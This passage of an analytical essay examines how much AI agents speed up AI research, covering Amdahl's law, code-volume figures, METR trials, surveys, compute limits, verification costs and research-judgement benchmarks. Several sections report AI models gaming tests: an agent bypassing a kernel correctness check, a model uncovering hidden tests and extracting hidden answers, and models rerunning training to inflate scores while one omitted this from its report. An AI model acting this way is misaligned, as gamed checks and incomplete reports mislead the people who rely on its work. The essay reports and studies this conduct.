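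Kernels need less of this preparation because an agent can test a new kernel against the old one, checking that it gives the same results in less time. A circuit that must keep its function has the same advantage. The strongest evidence for premises 1 and 2 in AI research comes from such cases, where an agent can try thousands of versions without asking anyone whether they are better. An agent that builds a new tool for examining training data has no old version to match, and a researcher still has to decide whether the tool reveals anything worth knowing.

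## How much faster research and other work become as a whole

AlphaEvolve's tiling rule cut Gemini's training time by only 1%, and training is only part of the work of developing a model. Premise 3 requires large gains on single tasks to speed up the work as a whole. That depends on how much of the work they affect and on whether people can rearrange the rest to make use of the faster parts.

### Amdahl's law

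The computer architect Gene Amdahl made the basic argument in 1967, about computers that split a calculation among several processors. If one part of a job gets faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

*S* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Here *p* is the share of the original time spent on the improved part, *s* is how many times as fast that part became, and 1 − *p* is the share of the original time spent on the unchanged part.

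Suppose a research project takes 100 days, 60 of which are spent writing and speeding up code. If agents do that part 52 times faster, the speed-up that Claude Mythos Preview reached in Anthropic's test, it takes a little over a day. The other work still takes 40 days, so the whole project takes about 41 days and runs about 2.4 times faster. Even if the coding took no time, the project would run only 2.5 times faster. Doing the coding twice as fast again would save only 14 hours, while halving the time for the other work would save 20 days and bring the total speed-up to 4.7 times.

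Once *s* is large, the overall speedup depends almost entirely on *p*. If the code had taken 90 of the 100 days, the same agents would have made the project 8.5 times faster.

Anthropic has already seen the effect that Amdahl's law describes, as human review became a new bottleneck when its staff produced more code. But the law assumes that the project stays the same, and a team that can produce code with very little effort may well run checks and experiments that it would once have skipped. The figures that AI companies publish are hard to interpret mainly because it is unclear how much this extra work is worth.

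### Code volume

Claude wrote over 90% of the code that Anthropic added in September 2026, according to an Anthropic securities filing that Infobae reported on in October. In the third quarter, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024.

The 90% share is compatible with no speed-up at all, since engineers might spend as long instructing Claude and reviewing its work as they used to spend typing. The 45-fold rise is better evidence of a change, but it is hard to interpret. Anthropic had reported an 8-fold rise for the second quarter and said that even this almost certainly overstated the productivity gain. Its research is very unlikely to have become five times faster in three months, so either the two figures measure different things or much of the new code is worth little.

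Kwa (2026), who works at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, worked out what the eightfold rise in code would imply for research. The view is his own, and some of his colleagues disagree. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time on code. If every project needed code and other work in fixed proportions, as Amdahl's law assumes, then even if coding took no time, the number of projects would only double, and so would the amount of code. An eightfold rise would be impossible, so researchers must be writing more code for each project than they used to.

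Kwa uses a standard formula from economics, the Cobb-Douglas function, in which extra code is still useful but each addition is worth less than the last:

*U* = *M*^*β*

*U* is the factor by which a researcher's total output rises, *M* is the factor by which code output rises, and *β* is the share of time that coding used to take. With *M* = 8 and *β* = 0.5, *U* is about 2.8. *U* changes little if code is a somewhat better or worse substitute for other work than the formula assumes. If code is a worse substitute, researchers must have become much faster at coding to produce eight times as much code, which leaves them more time for other work. If it is a better substitute, they have shifted much of their time to coding, so a smaller speed-up explains the same rise in code output. The two effects nearly cancel out when *M* is close to 8.

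The formula also treats a new line of code as equal to an old one, which Kwa doubts for several reasons. In one of METR's trials, ten developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. Kwa's colleagues also generate code they would never have written by hand, such as code for a diagram of how the tasks in a project depend on one another. Given these doubts, he estimates the gain in a researcher's output at probably over 2 times, and most likely around 2.5.

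For a 45-fold rise, the formula gives a gain of 6.7 times, which is more than Anthropic's own researchers reported in the spring. More likely, the number of lines no longer tracks the amount of research.

### What researchers report

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic considered a large gain plausible but expected the true figure to be somewhat lower.

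One advantage of an estimate like this over counting lines is that people can ignore code they know is useless. But they have to compare their month with a hypothetical one, and they may estimate speed when they mean to estimate value.

METR (2026) surveyed 349 software engineers, researchers, academics and other technical workers between February and April 2026, and asked separately about the speed and value of their work. The median respondent thought their tasks would have taken 3 times as long without AI. On three questions about value, the median gains were between 1.4 and 2 times. The gap makes sense if people use AI for tasks that have become easy but matter little. For example, a researcher might get a dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the project might not have needed one.

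Even the answers about value may be too high. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the questions. METR could look at the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff, who know how badly people have estimated such gains, reported smaller gains than any other group. In a review of an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff, METR (2026) recommended a larger sample and more finely graded answers, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one.

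If researchers at Anthropic exaggerate as much as the people in METR's survey seem to, their fourfold gain in output could mean about a two- to threefold gain in value, which would fit Kwa's estimate. This is only a rough check, because the two groups do different work and have different models.

### The work that Claude leads

Anthropic has since published an estimate that doesn't rely on its staff's impressions. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies regularly publish how much of their AI research is done by AI. To produce its own figure, Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from internal records of July 2026 and sorted them into a tree with 378 kinds of task at the finest level, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind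 of task, and a separate instance of Claude rated how far AI had automated it.

The ratings use a 0-to-5 scale from the research group Epoch AI, which had drawn up its own list of over sixty AI research tasks. At level 4, AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise. At level 5, it needs no people. By this method, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research in August, up from under 1% in February. Over 90% of the work involved at least close collaboration with Claude, and none of it reached level 5.

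The increase is striking, and it makes it harder to see AI as just another programming tool. But the rating depends on Claude's judgement of its own contribution, and it measures who did the work, not how long it took. If the 26% was a share of working time, and Claude now did that part instantly without affecting anything else, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. If Claude did the 26% ten times faster and another 64% one and a half times faster, research would be 1.8 times as fast. Anthropic's estimate is consistent with either, and with a much smaller gain if people have to spend a long time checking Claude's work.

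### METR's trials of software developers

A randomised trial avoids most of these problems because the researchers can time the work with and without AI. METR ran its first such trial between February and June 2025, with 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects they knew well. The developers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one, then compared the average times.

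The tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster. This result is still widely quoted, though it describes tools from early 2025, before most developers used agents.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. It covered more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. METR (2026) published the results in February:

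| Trial and group | Developers | Time per task when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2025 | 16 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Finishing a task in 18% less time means working 1.22 times as fast, far below the threefold speed-up in the survey. Both of the later results are also consistent with AI having no effect. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the data and estimated a speed-up of 6% overall, 12% on tasks where the developers had expected AI to save a lot of time, and 25% for the developer who seemed to gain the most.

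METR regards these numbers as unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made it harder to recruit people for tedious work. Some developers ran several agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, so they couldn't say how long a task had taken.

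The refusals are evidence that developers value AI much more than they did in early 2025, though not necessarily that it makes them much faster. METR concluded that developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026 than a year earlier, and began to redesign its experiments. Models have improved so much since the second trial that its results are best treated as a low starting point for estimating the current speedup.

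### Has AI progress itself sped up?

If AI makes research much faster, models should be improving faster too. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many benchmarks into one scale for comparing models across several years. In September 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

On 9 November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174, above both the earlier trend and the previous record of 169 set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November. Epoch AI reported a week later that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly matched it. The five-point gain equals about four months of progress at the earlier rate. Both releases are consistent with a faster pace, but two models are too few to establish it.

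METR studied the question with much more data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From August to October 2026, a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic, interviewed some 15 employees and examined internal figures, including the scores of unreleased models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

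The published case rests mainly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), though other reasonable analyses of the data give 1.1 to 2.9. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the scores of public models alone could be read as a single jump at Mythos Preview with no other change of pace. Adding unreleased models raised the estimate to 1.9, from about 1.7 earlier.

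When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that the index underrates Anthropic's older models, which would mean that part of the apparent acceleration isn't real. Another is that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

Outsiders can't fully check the conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. METR adds that much of this evidence could be interpreted in more than one way.

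Anthropic's own estimates have also risen. In April it said that AI was "well short" of doubling its pace of progress. SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic's public risk report in August still said the pace had not doubled, but with less confidence. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put the central estimate of the speedup just below 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that July's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that by November Anthropic was telling prospective investors it might "imminently" meet its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in its review, thinks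 Anthropic has already met that threshold.

A doubling therefore seems more likely than not for Anthropic on tasks that benchmarks can measure. These are also the tasks where agents can most easily get automatic feedback on whether they have succeeded, so progress on vaguer work may have sped up less.

### How much of the speed-up comes from tools

Progress can speed up for reasons other than AI doing research. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration when companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. On three measures of ability, reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. A fourth measure showed no acceleration. Companies had changed how they trained models and how much computing the models used to produce an answer. These changes are enough to explain the difference, even if AI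 agents did none of the research.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident the recent rise isn't due to faster growth in training compute, the most obvious alternative explanation. METR tentatively guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration and that other causes played a larger part in late 2025.

If the pace has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2 times the old one. AI would then be speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7 (2 / 1.2). With the lower estimate of 1.4 for all developers, the same calculation gives 1.3.

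Even METR's estimate of 1.7 covers every kind of AI help, including scripts that agents delete after ten minutes, answers to researchers' questions and overnight monitoring of training runs, as well as lasting kernels, skills and instruments. Because the estimate doesn't separate lasting tools from the rest, it supports premise 3 for AI assistance in general and sets only a rough upper limit on how much tools built by agents contribute.

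### Experiments need chips

A team with better tools can still be short of chips. Suppose it has enough chips to test ten ideas a month, and agents now let it think up and program fifty. It can pick the ten most promising, which may help considerably, but it can't test the other forty. The agents also run on chips, some of which could have run experiments.

This probably explains why a researcher's output can rise by more than the pace of research. Kwa cites a rough formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which

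speed of research = (researchers' output)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45.

If researchers get 2.8 times as much done with the same computing power, research runs only about 1.8 times faster. To double its speed, they would have to get 3.5 times as much done. A research speed-up of 1.7 times corresponds to researchers getting about 2.5 times as much done, which is Kwa's central estimate. The agreement is encouraging but may be partly luck, since each figure rests on someone's guess.

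Greenblatt's formula makes an assumption about how well labour can replace compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which describes how strongly a company changes its mix of two inputs when their relative price changes. If chips become half as expensive compared with researchers, a company with a *σ* of 1 will use twice as many chips per researcher. With a *σ* of 0, it won't change the mix, because each researcher needs a fixed number of chips.

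The table shows how much the result depends on *σ*. In each row, the same team gets ten times as much research labour, which could come from people or agents, while its chips stay the same. Labour has a weight of 0.55 throughout.

| Elasticity of substitution | Speed of research with ten times the labour | Highest possible speed with unlimited labour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.6 | 5.1 times | No limit |
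| 1 (Greenblatt's formula) | 3.5 times | No limit |
| 0.5 | 2.0 times | 2.2 times |
| 0 | No change | No change |

In a 2025 paper, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated *σ* using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They got two estimates, which are close to the top and bottom rows of the table. One is about 2.6, which would make labour a good substitute for compute, and the other is about 0, which would mean labour can't replace compute at all.

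The estimates conflict because they measure compute in different units. The higher estimate measures it in calculations. These became much cheaper over the decade, and the companies used far more of them per researcher, as they would if compute and researchers were good substitutes. The lower estimate measures compute in experiments at the scale of the largest models of the day. Those models grew so fast that each experiment became more expensive, even though calculations became cheaper. The companies didn't run fewer of these experiments per researcher, so researchers seem to have been no substitute for them.

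Which estimate is more relevant depends on whether small experiments can stand in for large ones. If they can, a team can use better tools to learn more from the chips it has. Karpathy's changes carried over to a larger model, which favours the higher estimate, but the supervision method that Anthropic's agents found didn't carry over cleanly to production models. The answer may well differ between kinds of research. Neither estimate is very strong evidence about today's laboratories, because the data come from only four companies, and mostly from years when agents did little of those companies' work.

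The best reply to the argument that limited computing power will hold back research is that better software gets more out of each chip. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) accepts that a fixed supply of chips limits how many experiments can run at once, but argues that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance has been falling quickly, so researchers can run the same experiments on fewer chips. One analysis found that the training efficiency of language models doubled about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. After allowing for improvements that this analysis leaves out, Forethought estimates a doubling time of about six months. At that rate, chips that run ten experiments a month today could run twenty of the same experiments a month half a year from now.

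Many of the tools agents build for AI research, such as faster kernels, save compute in this way. In the earlier example, the chart that revealed faulty data after one day had the same effect as making the team's cluster 50% larger.

The reply is sound for experiments of a fixed size. It is weaker if companies use the savings to train larger models, because their largest experiments then grow too. The six-month doubling also reflects all human research on efficiency, and the gains clearly due to agents are much smaller so far, such as the 1% from the tiling rule and the 11% from autoresearch. Self-made tools therefore ease the limit that chips impose, but there is no evidence yet that they do so fast enough to make up for a shortage of chips.

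### Ordinary work

Outside AI research, chips are seldom the main constraint, but Amdahl's law still applies. Dubach (2026) puts writing code at 25% to 35% of the work of developing software. The rest includes finding out what customers want, agreeing on a design, testing the software and releasing it. If developers write code twice as fast, the whole job becomes 14% to 21% faster. Even if writing code took no time, the whole job would be only 33% to 54% faster.

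Most jobs involve much less code than that. The lawyer with a script for finding missing clauses still has to negotiate the contract, and a company that analyses its trial data overnight still has to wait to see how its drug affects patients. AI's failures reduce the gain further. The Decoder reports that Anthropic halved its forecast of AI's effect on productivity after accounting for the tasks Claude fails at.

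The volume of code has also grown sharply in the wider economy. Anthropic says that GitHub, the platform that hosts most of the world's software projects, received about a billion code changes in all of 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026, about 14 times the earlier rate. But output per hour in US businesses outside farming rose by 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. That growth rate was at the low end of its range over the past two years, so there is no sign yet of a general acceleration.

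The figure is compatible with very large gains in a few kinds of work. If people used agents for 4% of their working hours and did that work twice as fast, output per hour across the economy would rise by about 2%. That rise would be hard to distinguish from ordinary growth in national statistics, which may also miss improvements in quality. But the 2.1% includes growth from better machines, better management and every other cause, so AI contributed less than that over the year unless productivity would otherwise have fallen.

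## Checking and judgement as limits on what AI can build

How much agents speed up work overall depends on which parts of it they can do well. So far they have done best where a program can check the result quickly, as with kernels, harnesses and Amazon's warehouse tools. They have done much worse at choosing research ideas and deciding which results to believe, where a check may take weeks or not exist.

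### Why cheap checks help so much

In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, published in early 2026 by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt explains why AI agents can often complete very large software engineering (SWE) tasks when the results are easy to check. An agent can write tests, run its program, fix whatever fails and repeat, for days if necessary. An early mistake rarely ruins the job, because a later test will probably expose it. Several agents can write tests separately, so that one agent's misunderstanding doesn't affect all the tests.

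This approach works only if the agent can improve the program in small steps and good tests are fairly easy to write and run. Greenblatt thinks it is less suited to software that relies on clever algorithms or on many machines working at once, because such software is hard to build piece by piece.

Greenblatt tried AI agents on two software projects that he thought would take a person between 3 and 30 years. After he spent an hour or two writing guidance, the agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on each, though the code was poor and had bugs. He also asked them to improve something in AI research that people had already optimised well. They made about as much progress as a strong professional would in a few days to slightly over a week. They spent most of their time on small adjustments, and were bad at finding ideas and choosing which to pursue. Greenblatt hasn't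 disclosed the tasks, so these are one experienced user's impressions, but the difference between the two kinds of work is large.

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with 50% reliability. Greenblatt estimated that the horizon was about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas than on METR's own tasks. He had expected it to be about 4 times longer. The horizon for 90% reliability was much shorter, perhaps hours or days.

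When a task is easy to check, a company can use the checks to reward a model during training, and an agent can use them while it works. Greenblatt thinks the second use matters more. He finds that agents do nearly as badly on tasks that the company can check but the agent can't as on tasks that are hard for anyone to check.

### Which parts of AI research qualify

Greenblatt thinks little current AI research is straightforwardly of this kind. The table lists his main examples and the type of check each allows.

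| Work | Possible check | Does it qualify? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal tools with a clear specification | Tests based on the specification | Yes |
| Faster code for an experiment | Comparison with the slow version at small scale | Yes |
| Changes to prompts and harnesses | A cheap benchmark | Yes, if a good one exists |
| Reinforcement learning environments | Inspection, which may miss flaws | Unclear |
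| Speeding up a full-scale training run | Expensive runs | Often not |
| Choosing ideas and interpreting results | Further research | No |

Full-scale training is hard to optimise because some optimisations change what the model learns. For example, if chips stop waiting for one another's results, they do more work per hour, but the model may turn out slightly worse, and only a long training run will show this. AlphaEvolve's tiling rule avoided this problem because it couldn't affect the mathematics.

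An agent that can test a kernel in ten seconds can run about 260,000 tests a month, enough to try nearly anything. If each test is a week-long training run on the company's main cluster, it can run only four, so its results depend almost entirely on which ideas it chooses to test. Greenblatt therefore expects that even very high ability on tasks that take little time and compute to check would by itself give a moderate speed-up, after which companies would soon run into some other limit.

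### How a bad test produces a bad tool

A search keeps whatever scores best, so it will tend to select tools that exploit flaws in the test. If 35 of the 50 crashes in a company's records were memory faults, a debugging tool that always blamed memory would score 70%. An agent that worked out the causes of 30 crashes would score only 60%, even though the first tool could never identify a network fault.

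A flawed test can cause more trouble when an agent searches through more candidates. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 versions of a kernel, and 10 are correct and faster than the original. If the test passes those 10 but also wrongly passes 2% of the other 990, about 20 bad kernels get through, making up two thirds of those that pass. The fastest kernel that passes is even more likely to be bad, because a kernel that skips part of the calculation can run much faster than one that does all of it.

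In February 2025, the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced that its agent, the AI CUDA Engineer, had written kernels 10 to 100 times faster than standard PyTorch code. Outside programmers soon found that some of the best results were wrong. Sakana then acknowledged that the agent had found a flaw in how the test code handled memory, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check.

Models have improved greatly since then, but the problem hasn't gone away. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that its pre-release tests of GPT-5.6 Sol had detected more cheating than with any other public model it had run in the same harness. In one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to uncover the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's ability depended heavily on how it counted such attempts. An agent that cheats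 this way when building a tool may deliver one that passes every test but fails in real use.

Where no program can check a result, a company may use a model as the judge, but AI systems can exploit a judge's faults too. *SoundnessBench* (2026) compares models' verdicts on machine-learning research proposals with those of experts. Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, caught only 5.4% of the unsound proposals with ordinary instructions. With harsher instructions it caught 55.6%, but it also rejected about a quarter of the sound ones. Newer models may be better judges, but they are also better at getting high ratings from a judge. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complains that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, whether or not the user wanted it.

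### What checking costs

Better tests usually cost more, and even ordinary ones can be the main expense. Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) report in *The RSI Tax* that checking takes about 75% to 94% of the cost of self-improvement. They gave agents 105 tasks from seven software projects and 89 in a computer terminal, and let each self-improvement method revise the agent's notes, skills or harness along the way. They ran everything with two models and counted the tokens spent on the tasks and on the improvements. The table averages the success rates over the four combinations of model and task set, and adds up the tokens.

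| Method | Tasks solved | Total tokens | Share of improvement tokens spent on checking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No improvement | 54.5% | 0.93 billion | None |
| A short note about past failures | 59.2% | 0.95 billion | None |
| Meta-Harness | 57.1% | 2.55 billion | 74.8% |
| EvoSkill | 55.4% | 3.04 billion | 78.1% |
| RRSI | 54.9% | 2.73 billion | 93.6% |

The figure is correct, but it is a share of only the tokens spent on improvement. Checking took about 48% to 61% of all tokens, including those spent on the tasks. Much of this checking repeated earlier tests. In one of the four combinations, EvoSkill used 497 million tokens to retest versions it had already kept, compared with 182 million to do the tasks.

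The short note did best and cost almost nothing. Every four tasks, the model read records of its recent failures and rewrote the note, using at most 2,048 tokens, which the agent read before each task. Nobody tested whether each new note was better than the one it replaced.

The method still depended on checking, because the model learned which tasks had failed from tests that the benchmark's creators had written. An office with no such tests couldn't use the method in the same way. Each software project also had only 15 tasks, after which the agent started again with nothing, so an expensive new harness had little time to recover its cost. Under the break-even rule, a search like the one behind AIDE² can still be worthwhile if thousands of people use the result. But the checks in this experiment were ordinary software tests, and the cost would be far higher if each check required training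 a model.

### Tests of research judgement

When a check takes that many resources, an agent needs research judgement, the skill of choosing problems and experiments and deciding which results to trust. Researchers have recently begun to test this skill directly.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes an Epoch AI test of whether models can invent a training method. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 were each given 3,000 GPU-hours, without internet access, to beat a strong existing method for further training a finished model. Their work was compared with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method humans had recently invented that trains a model on its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper that introduced SDPO.

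GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, or 15% after allowing for its method's slower training. It seems to have done this by adapting methods it already knew. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. When they failed to make progress, both models reran nearly identical training and kept the luckiest results. Their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate their scores, and Fable 5 wrote that it was doing it "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). GPT-5.6 Sol's report didn't mention the reruns. A research manager would have to check every such report, which would use up much of the time the agents had saved.

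SDPO is a demanding standard. Researchers publish the ideas that work, and most people with 3,000 GPU-hours and a free choice of topic wouldn't match a good recent paper either. The later runs are more worrying in one respect, because even a good idea wasn't enough. GPT-6 Astra, which had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, rebuilt part of the method but fell short of the original. Claude Fable 5.1 began to implement SDPO and abandoned it after several disappointing experiments. The models also had to judge whether a poor early result came from the idea itself or from a fault in their implementation.

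In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) saw the same weakness in a different setting. They took the research questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and separate GPU time. One question was about controlling the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tabular data receives data of an unexpected kind. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as if for a leading conference.

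The two agents' work received scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had done nearly all the engineering, including fixing broken GPU machines and running hundreds of experiments. Their first ideas resembled the original authors' ideas, but they dropped the ambitious ones after small tests on made-up or hand-picked data. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after 5 hours. Both finished with more than half their model budget unspent.

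The agents' AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later found, but the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims when they should have started again. A second attempt at one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own harness, failed in much the same ways.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had written them. The reviewers had also spent months on their own answers and may have preferred them. Kirgis and colleagues have published the reviews, and material from the runs, so that others can judge. At least some of the faults, such as exceeding the conference's page limit, don't depend on anyone's preferences.

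Models also have trouble judging research proposals, which is a smaller task than doing research. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score proposals, discuss their disagreements and score the proposals again. They kept 92 pairs of proposals where the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five. The best model, Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of pairs. Another researcher would agree on an estimated 77%, and guessing would give 50%. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, though they are among the best models on general tests of agents.

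Each model's score could be off by about 10 points because there are so few pairs, so the ranking of models means little. The lack of clear progress is more informative, since the same models have improved rapidly at almost everything else. A reader of *TASTE* objected on the forum LessWrong that the human experts seemed to have spent only about ten minutes per proposal and that Fable 5 had used few tokens and no web search. The benchmark also measures agreement with experts, who can all be wrong about which idea will work.

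*IdeaTaste* (2026) partly avoids this last problem by looking at what researchers went on to do. Six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals based on the literature up to 2025, and the benchmark compares these with the papers that people published in 2026. The proposals covered many of the same topics as the papers but seldom took the same concrete approaches. When experts reviewed proposals without knowing where they came from, they rated the ideas that matched no human paper lowest, which suggests that these were not good ideas that people had missed.

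### Where models match or beat people

The best evidence on the other side comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which tested judgement separately from coding. The model under test only described experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed agent, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the code. The eight tasks included selecting training data and modelling human preferences, and each attempt was allowed 40 hours on a single GPU. Human experts worked under the same rules, without AI help in designing experiments, and the best human attempt at each task became the standard.

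Claude Opus 5.5 reached comparable scores with 2.3 times less computing than the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it could reach a result in about 17 hours that took the expert all 40. Its runs cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts'. An audit found no cheating in the final submissions of the newest models, so the result doesn't seem to come from exploiting the tests.

On this measure, the best models' advantage has doubled about every three months since December 2025. But the quality of their final results relative to the experts' has doubled only every 14.6 months, and that pace hasn't increased. Models' speed at matching experts is improving much faster than their ability to surpass them.

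TasteVal and TASTE seem to conflict because they test different situations. In TasteVal the model gets a score after every experiment and can correct a bad choice a few hours later, while in TASTE it has to choose between two proposals without any results. Jaffe and Sherburn designed their tasks to be easy to check and give quick feedback, so Opus 5.5's success extends Greenblatt's account from writing code to designing experiments. It is weaker evidence about work where the first useful result takes a month.

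Anthropic has tested how well AI models choose the next step in real research. It selected 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone in an unhelpful direction, all from sessions with Claude between January and March 2026. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the researcher's choice or the tested model's was better. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview, about five months newer, won 64%.

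Mythos Preview beat the researchers in 64% of the moments tested, but Anthropic chose moments when the researchers had erred, so the result doesn't show that the model has better judgement overall. The rise from 51% to 64% is still evidence of improvement, because both models were tested on the same moments.

Agents have also beaten researchers at a whole project with a measurable goal. In the study on weak supervisors, Anthropic's agents designed every experiment and did far better than two researchers, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules.

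### Whether ordinary progress needs much judgement

Anthropic gives a good reply to people who think a lack of judgement will hold agents back. Ideas as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart. In between, researchers mostly make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude does this work well. Even if Claude never develops good judgement, each researcher could direct far more work. Jack Clark makes a similar argument in his newsletter, Import AI. He sees little evidence that AI can produce big new insights, but he argues that research needs few of them and that better engineering alone would still make companies faster.

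Greenblatt largely agrees. He believes that much current progress comes from fairly uninteresting research, and that very fast engineers with mediocre judgement would speed it up a lot. Karpathy's autoresearch run is an example. According to *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, the changes that helped were things like adjusting the constants of a standard training algorithm. Some changed the random seed, which normally affects results only by chance. Karpathy found the agents timid with open-ended ideas, but together their small changes cut training time by 11%.

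In the essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, members of the Kirgis team accept that agents can speed up narrow work such as making models more efficient, but argue that this won't lead to broad self-improvement. They mention that they are known for doubting such predictions. In their own study, they acknowledge that nobody knows how much of the leading companies' progress depends on open-ended research, which would decide the matter.

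The reply is probably right about big ideas, but routine work requires more judgement than the reply suggests. When a company scales something up to see what breaks, someone still has to choose what to scale up, and a wrong choice can occupy thousands of chips for weeks. Greenblatt's formula gives a rough estimate: if poor choices waste half of a company's computing, research runs at 73% of its former speed, and the company needs about 1.8 times as much research labour to make up for it. Agents could supply the extra labour, but if labour can't replace chips, no number of agents will make up the loss.

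### Instruments as a substitute for judgement

Agents might also build tools that make good judgement less necessary. Suppose a researcher's ideas work three times in ten and an agent's work one time in ten. To find one that works, the researcher needs a little over three tests on average, and the agent needs ten. If a new instrument cuts the cost of each test to a third, the agent can find a working idea for what the researcher used to spend. The researcher would still spend less than the agent if both used the instrument, but the company could leave the search to the agent.

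Greenblatt already does something similar in his own safety research. His biggest problem on small projects is that agents make poor choices or think a result is good when it isn't. He compensates by having them do the project much more thoroughly, including a lot of low-value work. This lets them complete straightforward research that would take a person a day to a few weeks.

TasteVal also suggests that instruments could help a great deal, because models choose experiments well when they get quick, reliable scores. A chart that shows on the first day that a run is failing, or a small experiment that predicts the result of a large one, replaces a slow check with a quick one. Such instruments would move some of the work at the bottom of Greenblatt's table towards the top.

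But an agent has to act on what a tool finds. In the Kirgis study, reviewers identified the main faults in the agents' papers, but the agents mentioned the most damaging objections alongside trivial ones and treated them all alike, a problem that more reviewers wouldn't have fixed.

A quick check also has to predict the result of the slow one. In the weak-supervisor project, Anthropic's agents had an excellent score to work with, but it was a poor guide to larger models. Before researchers can rely on a small experiment to predict large training runs, they have to compare its predictions with several large runs, which are the experiments it is supposed to replace.

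## Whether each round of tool-building speeds up the next

Premise 4 is that each gain from tool-building helps produce the next. For example, an instrument that lets agents run experiments with fewer resources can help them build a better instrument, which reduces the resources needed even further. Many tools help at least a little with making later tools, so the question is how much each gain contributes to the next round.

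### The follow-on ratio

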